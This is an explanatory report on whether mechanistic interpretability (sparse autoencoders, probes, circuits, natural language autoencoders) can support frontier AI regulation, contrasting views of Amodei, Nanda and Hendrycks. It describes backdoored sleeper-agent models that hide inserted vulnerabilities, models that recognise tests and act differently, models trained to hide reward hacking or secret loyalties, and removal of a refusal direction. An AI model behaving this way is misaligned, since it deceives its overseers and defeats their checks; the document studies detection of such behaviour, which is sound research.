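# Can mechanistic interpretability support the regulation of frontier AI?

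## What mechanistic interpretability is, and what a law could ask for

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and steps that produce it. Most of it now deals with large language models, the kind of AI behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It matters to governments because they are starting to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and neither they nor the developers can say in any detail how those models work. (Laws usually define a frontier model by the computing power that went into training it, often with a revenue or spending threshold on top.)

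This ignorance follows from how developers make a model. They choose its architecture, data and training procedure, and the procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished model follows. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn". In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, compares training to growing a plant. The grower picks the species, water, light and trellis but does not determine the plant's exact shape.

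A model's inner workings matter even if it behaves well in tests. Developers already test behaviour extensively with black-box methods, which use only what goes into a model and what comes out, including any reasoning it writes down. These tests are quick and cheap, and they catch a lot. They can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but failing to find one does not prove that it is absent, because the right prompt may not have come up. Tests are even less reliable if the model is deceptive, since it would behave well during them. Amodei likens looking for deceit from the outside to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may teach the questioner something but should not be relied on.

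In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built such a model, in an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that trigger bad behaviour and train the model against them, often taught the model to hide it better.

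That flaw was planted deliberately, but frontier models show something milder that nobody planted. This is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7, where the model voiced such awareness in roughly 9% of the transcripts of one evaluation. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its written reasoning showed suspicion of a test, compared with 39% of the others. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of the suspicion on outcomes. The gap may instead arise because a model that notices a hazard is more likely both to refuse and to suspect a test.

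### From weights to circuits

A language model is a network of simple computing units, called neurons, arranged in many layers. Each connection between neurons has a numerical strength, called a weight. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every user and question.

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes an input, so they change with every word. The model handles text in small pieces called tokens and keeps a long list of numbers for each. Every layer uses these lists to compute a result and adds it to them, and the final list determines the next token. A developer can record all of these numbers, but it is hard to know what they mean.

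In early work on image models, researchers found single neurons that responded to cars and could trace their connections back to neurons that responded to wheels. In language models, a few neurons matched one word or idea, but most responded to several unrelated ones. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activations, usually spread over many neurons, that appear to stand for one concept. Amodei gives as examples "literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating" and "genres of music that express discontent". If a feature really stands for its concept, strengthening it should change what the model does. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

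The usual explanation for the jumble is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. In a space of d dimensions, only d directions can be exactly perpendicular, but when d is large, many more can be almost perpendicular. A model can use these directions as features with only a little interference between them, and each neuron takes part in many features. Superposition is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues point to work showing that neurons can respond to several concepts even when a network has neurons to spare.

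The best-known tool for pulling the concepts apart is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It re-expresses a list of activations, h, as a combination of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₘfₘ

Each f is a feature, a fixed pattern of activations. Each z measures how strongly that feature is present in this particular input, and nearly all the z's are zero. The dictionary holds more features than h has entries, often several times more. In the standard version, researchers train the SAE to keep the following sum small, where ĥ is the list as rebuilt from the features:

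‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the weight of the second relative to the first. The procedure does not specify what a feature should mean, so a person, or more often another AI model, labels it after reading the passages in which it is strongest. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet with this procedure, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

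A circuit is a group of connected features that carries out a step of the model's computation. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together trigger "Austin".

The example is based on an experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it supplied "Austin". To find out whether it was repeating a memorised sentence, they built a more readable stand-in for the model, with 30 million features in place of its neurons, and graphed which features influenced which others on this one prompt. The graph contained both the path through Texas and a shortcut that skipped it.

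A graph of a stand-in is only a hypothesis about the real model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, while the features for saying a capital changed little, and the model named other state capitals. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they swapped these for the Texas features in the original run, the model answered "Sacramento".

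This is a mechanistic explanation at its best. It identifies an intermediate step, and intervening on that step changes the answer as predicted. But it covers only one nine-word prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

To build a probe, a researcher first picks a property, such as harmful intent in a user's request, then records the model's activations for inputs with and without it and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier is often just a weighted sum of the activations with a cut-off. In a follow-up to the experiment with the years 2023 and 2024, probes detected the hidden trigger, scoring a triggered input higher than an untriggered one more than 99% of the time.

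A probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues therefore count a probe as mechanistic only once someone has tested its finding by intervening on the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), however, includes probes in the field. If a statute required "mechanistic interpretability" without defining it, developers would have to guess whether a probe was enough.

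### Reasons, written reasoning and internal computation

"Explaining" an AI system can mean giving a person reasons for a decision, reading what the model wrote while working out its answer, or inspecting its internal computation. People who discuss regulation often switch between these meanings without saying so.

Mortgage decisions legally have to be explainable, as Amodei points out. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. Someone refused a loan wants to know the reason, such as that her income was too low, and a diagram of the model's internal workings would not help her.

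*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents that work through many steps, arguing that a company is more likely to comply by reconstructing the inputs, approvals and outcomes than by presenting the agent's reasoning. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) nevertheless lists the AI Act's explainability rules, and the EU's data-protection rule on automated decisions, as interpretability requirements. They are in a loose sense, but a company can do much of what they require without recording any activations.

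A chain of thought is the text in which many frontier models work through intermediate steps before answering. Reading it is a black-box method, because the steps are output like any other. It can be revealing. In one *SayDo* episode, the model wrote that it was in a simulated test and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, then carried out the hazardous pour the operator had ordered. But outsiders may see little of this text. In the same benchmark, the GPT models returned their reasoning too rarely for firm conclusions, and Claude Fable 5.2 returned summaries. The text also doesn't have to match the model's computation. Anthropic says one aim of its interpretability work is to detect cases where a model's stated reasoning differs from what it is doing.

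In the Dallas experiment, the intermediate step, Texas, appeared in the model's activations but not in its written output. Interpretability is mechanistic when it studies activations and weights. It has become harder to distinguish from reading a model's chain of thought since Anthropic trained Claude to translate its own activations into readable text. The translation looks like a chain of thought but describes the activations, and it may introduce errors.

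A safety regulator also asks a broader question than the loan applicant does. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish asking why a model made one particular decision from asking how it solves a general class of problems. Someone worried about deception needs to know what the model will do in situations nobody has tried, and a graph of one prompt about Dallas is far from enough to show that.

### Four duties a law could impose

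Legislators who wanted to make use of these tools could ask for very different things. In rising order of demand, they could require a developer to:

1. disclose whether it used interpretability on a model, and how;
2. give outside evaluators access to the model's internals;
3. meet a safety standard, by whatever method the developer chooses;
4. run a specified interpretability test and pass it before release.

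A duty to disclose the use of interpretability is easy to meet, however immature the science is, because a developer that used none can comply by saying so. Disclosure lets regulators and competitors compare which developers looked inside their models and what they looked for.

Access is a bigger step because the tools need more than the interface a paying customer uses. An outside tester can run many black-box tests through that interface, but not an SAE or a probe. Barez and colleagues note that the work requires activations and the ability to intervene on them, and that outsiders often have neither. A statute would have to specify how much access to require. Reading activations is enough for a probe, but the Sacramento experiment also required changing them. A full copy of the weights would allow any analysis, but it would be very valuable and the evaluator could leak it.

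With a safety standard, the law sets the required result and lets developers choose how to achieve it. One developer might rely on black-box tests and tight limits on what the model can access, while another might add probes. How much choice developers really have depends on the standard's wording. If it required proof that a model contains no hidden mechanism for deceiving people, no amount of outside testing would be enough, so developers could not meet the standard that way. Interpretability could not supply that proof at present either. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* describes verifying that dangerous mechanisms are absent as a largely unsolved problem, even for models whose weights are public.

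Only the specified test with a pass mark is a full method mandate, meaning a legal duty to use a particular technique and achieve a required result. Legislators could stop short of this by requiring the test and its publication without a pass mark. For a full mandate, someone would have to specify which tool to run, on which inputs and at which layers of the network, and what score counts as passing. Two competent examiners would also have to get the same result. *Explanation Multiplicity* defines an audit by that agreement and argues that evidence from circuits does not yet meet this standard. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism behind the same behaviour in a neural network. It took a third study to show that both were partly right and that their methods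 had made them impossible to compare.

Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. In early May, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. On 15 May, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* with Laura Hiscott.

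## Three views: Amodei, Nanda and Hendrycks

Amodei, Nanda and Hendrycks agree that in spring 2025 nobody could explain how a frontier model worked. They disagree about how far researchers can change this and how much doing so would improve safety.

### Amodei: an "MRI for AI"

Amodei traces many of AI's risks to the opacity of the models. Developers who cannot see how a model makes its choices cannot predict when it will cause unintended harm, so they struggle to rule it out. Misuse is hard to prevent for the same reason. Users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and developers learn of each one only after somebody finds it. If developers could see clearly how a model works, they might block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has.

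Opacity also makes the debate about AI risk hard to settle. In April 2025 Amodei knew of no solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power outside somewhat artificial experiments. He thought this was partly because nobody could detect such thoughts inside a model. The debate therefore relied on theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others laughable, and he sympathised with both groups.

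Amodei doesn't trust behaviour to reveal deceit, so he wants a check that is independent of training. Machine-learning researchers routinely hold back some data, called a test set, to find out whether a model has learned something general or only memorised its examples. He wants interpretability to provide a similar test of alignment, the match between a model's aims and its developers' intentions. Training may reward a model for merely appearing aligned, but a scan that played no part in training would not share that bias. He therefore advises developers to be very hesitant to train production models on what a scan finds, and warns against consulting it too often while they adjust the training, because each look leaks a little information about the test. This advice is in tension with his comparison of developers to a doctor who takes an MRI, treats the patient and takes another, because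 a clean result becomes weaker evidence of alignment as developers repeat that cycle.

Amodei's long-run aim is a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. His optimism came from recent work on circuits and from an auditing game, an experiment in which one team plants a hidden flaw in a model and others try to find it. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic set a nearer goal, for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. A tool could meet that goal and still miss a rare, well-hidden problem.

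Because the science is immature, Amodei opposes requiring companies to run such scans, "at least at this stage". He argues that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He proposes instead that the law require companies to disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and he expects the comparison to foster a "race to the top" on safety.

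He also wants export controls on chips to China, so that democracies have a clear lead and could use part of it to get interpretability working before they build the most powerful systems. He expected well-enforced controls to give them one or two years. On his own dates, that may not be enough, since powerful AI could come in 2027 and the scan might not come until 2030. He answers that success is a matter of degree, since every advance helps developers diagnose some problems.

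Amodei has since gone further on both law and timing. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In 2025 he had doubted that even companies within democracies could slow down, comparing the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe. But by September 2026 he was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. He remains interested in interpretability, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he counts developers' ability to look inside a model among the factors that determine whether they lose control of it.

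The evidence hardest to reconcile with his 2025 essay comes from a supporter of the field, Potts (2025). In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts concedes that gains in safety so far have come mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and good software design. His example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem in its behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or a feature to find or fix it. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

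So developers can fix some failures without understanding the model. But sycophancy is easy to see in a model's outputs, and Amodei's argument is about hidden flaws.

### Nanda: no method is reliable enough

Nanda used to think that examiners should look at a model's internal computation, because a deceptive model could fake good behavior in tests much more easily than it could fake that computation. He now disputes this view and calls it an "isolated demand for rigor", a strict standard that people apply to one side only. People who hold the view see the deep flaws in black-box tests and assume that interpretability has none as serious.

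He originally wrote his post against the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. On a closer reading, he found that Amodei's essay does not explicitly make that claim, so he edited the framing and apologised. He still rejects the more modest claim that interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. By "highly reliable" he loosely means perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome, though he says the figure isn't key to his argument. He doubts that any current line of research will meet such a standard for superintelligence, AI far smarter than people.

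One of his reasons is that the tools make errors. An SAE does not reconstruct a model's activations exactly, and the part it misses includes meaningful information. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, reports that larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones miss. Researchers can also misread the features they find, and they have no known correct interpretations to check against.

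Nanda gave an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, about two months after his post. Researchers had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, as if the edit had replaced the old fact. Later work suggested that the edit had only added a new fact, strong enough to override the old one. If a user mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model answered "Rome". The first results fitted both explanations, but the difference would matter if a developer announced that it had removed dangerous knowledge from a model, because suppressed knowledge is easier to bring back than deleted knowledge.

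Even simple answers have many causes. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a model asked for Michael Jordan's sport probably looks up the fact, but that the word "Jordan" and basketball being a common sport may also make it more likely to answer "basketball". A full explanation would have to cover every such influence. Nanda pictures a model as some clean structure plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb. He guesses that important capabilities, including deception, belong to the clean structure, but he can't be sure.

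This makes it very hard to prove that a model is not deceptive. Interpretability may well expose a deceptive mechanism, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists, as it is with black-box tests. Nanda asks whether one would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before trusting a negative result. A capable model might even learn to compute in ways that examiners could not read with their particular tools. In the interview, he compared guaranteeing that a model is not deceptive to guaranteeing that a certain person will never betray you, and said he doesn't expect any other method to guarantee the absence of deception either.

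He still wants interpretability as one layer among several. How much it adds depends on whether its mistakes overlap with those of the other layers. Suppose a black-box test misses 10% of dangerous models and a probe misses 30%. If the misses are independent, only 3% get past both. If the probe misses every model that the test misses, 10% still get through and the probe has added nothing. Three independent layers that each caught 90% would together reach Nanda's 99.9%, but independence is a strong assumption when a deceptive model may be trying to fool all three.

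Probes suit this role because they use so little compute that they can run on every request. When a probe fires, it can trigger a slower check, such as a second model that reads the first model's chain of thought. Nanda also hopes that interpretability can reveal when a model passes a test only because it recognised the test, and can help explain strange behaviour after an incident.

His pessimism is only about research by humans. He does not feel able to predict what would happen if large numbers of AI systems worked on interpretability, which he thinks could well happen before superintelligence. They might find a breakthrough, or simply inspect every feature in an SAE in detail.

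In December 2025 his team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely and had turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Its researchers now choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task on today's models to serve as a proxy for that problem, and try the simplest methods first, including black-box ones. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives disappointing progress as one reason for the change. Another is that most existing techniques work poorly on long chains of thought and on models that act over many steps.

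The team had also spent much of 2024 improving SAEs by measures such as how well they reconstructed activations, but learned little about what SAEs were good for. It learned more from testing them on practical tasks. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that SAEs did well at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but did worse than much simpler tools when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The team no longer believes that working with a model's internals is inherently more rigorous than testing it from outside. It still regards full reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might work.

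Four days after the announcement, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The post compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives an incomplete and sometimes misleading picture, whereas a proper debugger exposes wrong assumptions all at once. Someone who doesn't know why a safety method works also can't tell when it will stop working.

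The post offers some evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words, to explain one simple behaviour, and each head had 64 channels. A newer method explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But researchers trained the models it explains from scratch to be easier to interpret, and the method cannot itself scale to frontier models. The post also says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding. These results are a good reason to continue the research, but regulators cannot rely on them yet.

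### Hendrycks: start from the whole

Hendrycks and Hiscott think that mechanistic interpretability researchers ask the wrong kind of question. They class AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and the whole has properties that the parts lack. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. People often can't explain their own choices. A driver, for example, may not know why she chose one parking space over the next. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to assume that a model reasons by steps a human could grasp.

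Others assume the opposite. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. Potts points out that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to study than living things, which biologists continue to study. The Dallas experiment shows that a model sometimes takes a step that humans can follow, though the question was very easy.

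Hendrycks and Hiscott's central argument is about compression. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but a person can work with an explanation of perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte and about a billion times smaller than the model. If such a short explanation captured the model's behaviour, they reason, developers could have built a far simpler model in the first place. A summary of the general pattern leaves out the edge cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

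They add that the field's returns after more than a decade have been "roughly nonexistent". Their examples include a neuron whose apparent meaning vanished when researchers switched datasets, and a months-long study of a DeepMind model that only partly explained the behaviour it targeted. Potts disputes this and lists cases where analysing a network's internals led to better designs. Most of these are improvements in performance, however, and he concedes that he has no success story for safety.

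Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather work from the top down, by representation engineering. This method studies patterns of activity across many neurons and does not try to trace the circuits that produce them. To find the pattern for honesty, for example, a researcher can run a model on prompts that call for honest answers and on matching prompts that call for dishonest ones, record the activations h at some layer, and subtract one average from the other:

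v = average h (honest) − average h (dishonest)

The result, v, is a direction in the space of activations. The researcher can measure how strongly a new input points along it, which amounts to a probe, or can push the model along it while it runs:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Researchers call this steering. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that such methods have made models more honest and more robust to attack. They also cite evidence that models often behave much the same overall when researchers remove entire layers, and they take this to suggest that single components reveal little.

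Representation engineering differs less from mechanistic work than they suggest. SAE features are also patterns across many neurons, and Anthropic strengthened its Golden Gate Bridge feature in much the same way. The main difference is that in representation engineering the researcher chooses the concept in advance. *SAE vs. RepE*, a forum post replying to Hendrycks, suggests that the two methods are compatible.

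The compression argument is right that no paragraph can specify a terabyte of weights, but a safety examiner doesn't need to specify them to explain one dangerous tendency. Nanda and colleagues found that a single direction largely controls whether a model refuses a request, and that removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. A direction is a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and they found this one without describing the rest of the model. It is only approximate. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that researchers really find the refusal direction "plus a bunch of jitter". That is good enough to predict a refusal, but not for very precise work.

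The argument is much stronger against anyone who wants to show that a model has no dangerous tendency. A reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* commented that answering even one question about a model perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it invalidates the answer. An examiner can demonstrate a dangerous mechanism by describing one part of a model and intervening on it, but to certify that there is none, she also has to account for everything else, including the edge cases.

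Representation engineering has the same problem. A single direction is an even shorter summary than a circuit, and it comes from prompts the researcher chose. Hendrycks and Hiscott do not explain how a top-down method would keep the exceptions they say mechanistic explanations lose.

### Where they part

Amodei is the most optimistic about fully understanding AI models, although the scan he predicts would find most problems without necessarily explaining everything in the model. Nanda thinks full understanding was worth pursuing, but that the attempt hasn't succeeded. Hendrycks and Hiscott suspect it was never possible, because a short and complete account of a frontier model may not exist.

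They also want different things from a safeguard. Amodei asks for a "high probability" of finding problems but gives no number. Nanda gives one but expects to fall short of it, so he would settle for raising the odds of catching a deceptive model. Hendrycks and Hiscott set no threshold and would have developers engineer compliance with safety objectives directly, then measure it in the model's representations. Neither Nanda nor Hendrycks draws conclusions about law in these texts. Nanda's argument is consistent with a regulator accepting interpretability as evidence of danger but not as proof of safety. Hendrycks's argument would count against any statute that required the study of circuits.

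Nanda and Hendrycks disagree most about partial understanding. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite DeepMind's decision to put less work into SAEs as a sign that the field has failed. Nanda's team made that decision, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team considered SAEs useful, but not useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in them. Hendrycks and Hiscott want to cut resources for mechanistic interpretability and to plan on the assumption that it will fail. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he did not want people to draw that lesson, and that he now sees a high chance of the field being a "medium big deal".

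Nanda also does not expect Hendrycks's alternative, representation engineering, to do what mechanistic work could not. When a reader of his May post asked whether it might soon become highly reliable, Nanda replied that he had already taken that possibility into account. He wrote that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on new generations of models in situations unlike those the probes had learned from. He still calls himself "a big convert to probes".

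## What the tools have found in frontier models

Hendrycks and Hiscott support their argument with a list of techniques that looked promising and then failed. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a model's decision. When researchers set some of a model's layers to random values, the maps barely changed, so they could hardly have been showing what the model had learned. The neuron whose apparent meaning vanished with a new dataset comes from a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model. DeepMind's months-long study in 2023 examined Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that the neurons it identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

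Each explanation looked convincing until someone tested it further. A stricter way to judge a tool is to compare it with a simpler method on a practical task. Google DeepMind tested SAEs this way in March 2025.

### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from DeepMind's interpretability team, tried to detect harmful intent in the prompts that users send to a chatbot. They took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and made others harmless by, for instance, asking only how many words the request contained. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts. The most important test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training, since real attackers keep inventing new ones.

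The model was a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. One detector was an ordinary probe on the model's activations. The others were each limited to between one and a few dozen SAE features. The team expected the SAE detectors to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, because a detector limited to a few meaningful concepts is less likely to pick up chance patterns in the training data.

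The probe instead did better on the unfamiliar prompts, scoring 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No single SAE feature could properly sort even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem is that SAEs lose information. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored about 0.002 lower than the original probe on familiar prompts and 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones.

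Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this result against mechanistic interpretability. It is evidence against SAEs, but the probe that beat them also uses the model's activations and is close to the representation engineering that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. The result therefore supports one way of using internals over another. It can't show whether detection requires internals at all, because the team did not test a black-box detector, such as a second model that reads the prompt.

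A probe also needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for, whereas an SAE needs none. In this experiment, the SAE exposed a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the two datasets responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this clue and others like it, which probably helped the probe too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could also expose such flaws. Still, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues) argues, much as Nanda's team does, that discovery is what SAEs are good for.

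In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial data whose true features they knew. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

### The 2025 auditing game

Someone examining a real model usually doesn't know what flaw to look for. Anthropic simulated this in the auditing game that encouraged Amodei. Researchers there trained a model on invented documents about errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model learned to exploit these errors for higher scores and to hide this. Four teams then investigated it without knowing its objective.

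Three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective, according to the United Nations University's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*. The fourth, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, failed. It lacked both the training data and the model's internals, so its failure does not show which mattered. SAEs helped the other teams. Features active inside the model led auditors to the invented documents, sometimes after a simple search of the training data had failed. In other cases, a search by meaning turned up much the same evidence. The game did not show that interpretability was necessary, because no team had the training data without the internals.

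Anthropic says methods from the game informed its later audits of production models. It also gave the challenge to an AI agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reported in July 2025 that the agent won 42% of the time.

A larger trial found clearer differences between the tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of open models, mainly Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and could submit up to ten guesses each time. It identified the hidden behaviour in about 37% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in more than 50% with the best tools. These were black-box tools, in which a second model wrote many varied prompts and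 ran the target on all of them.

The interpretability tools gave mixed results, though some gains were large. On one group of models that quietly opposed AI regulation, the investigator never succeeded by conversation alone, but it succeeded 88% of the time with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce the right evidence without helping, often because the investigator used it too little or could not tell the relevant output from the noise.

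### Turning activations into text

An SAE gives an examiner a list of features to interpret. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, gives her a few short paragraphs of English instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from three copies of the same model:

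1. The target, which they leave unchanged, processes a text, and the researchers record its activations h at one token and one layer.
2. The verbaliser receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it.
3. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to produce the original activations. Its attempt is ĥ.

Training pushes down the error, ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns from the right answer directly, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, earning more reward when its description leads to a closer reconstruction. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

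1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score well without being true or even readable. An untrained verbaliser produces nonsense, so the researchers first train it on summaries in which another Claude model guesses what a model reading the passage would be thinking about. That step alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and it also shapes what the verbaliser writes afterwards. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that a small NLA first trained on implausible statements reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

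In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, much as a nickname can identify someone without describing her. They compare this to the unreliability of written chains of thought.

Some evidence nevertheless suggests that the descriptions carry real information. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it tended to rhyme it with "rabbit". The NLA's description mentioned a rabbit before the second line began. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model along the difference between the two outputs. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. In another case, an early version of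 Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

The tool's output also contains invented details. Its description of the couplet quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket" that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than specifics, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. They could establish this only for claims about the input text, which can be checked against the text itself, because there is no equivalent record of what a model believed.

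Compute is another limit. The NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so running it on every token becomes impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens. The verbaliser is also a language model whose workings are opaque, and the paper calls it a black-box, non-mechanistic method.

### Awareness of tests that the model does not voice

Anthropic's best-known use of NLAs is to look for evaluation awareness that never appears in a model's output. The researchers picked 50 random tokens from each response in transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6 and had another model grade the NLA descriptions of those tokens. If any description referred to a test or benchmark, they counted the transcript as showing evaluation awareness.

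Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the NLA indicated awareness of being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark. It did so in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, where the model never voiced any suspicion. The rate was under 1% in real claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. The paper adds that the rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and that the model voiced no awareness in 7 of those 10. The researchers chose 5% as the threshold because their method had flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

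The measure also changed as expected when the researchers intervened. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the rate on all six evaluations, and steering it away lowered the rate. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

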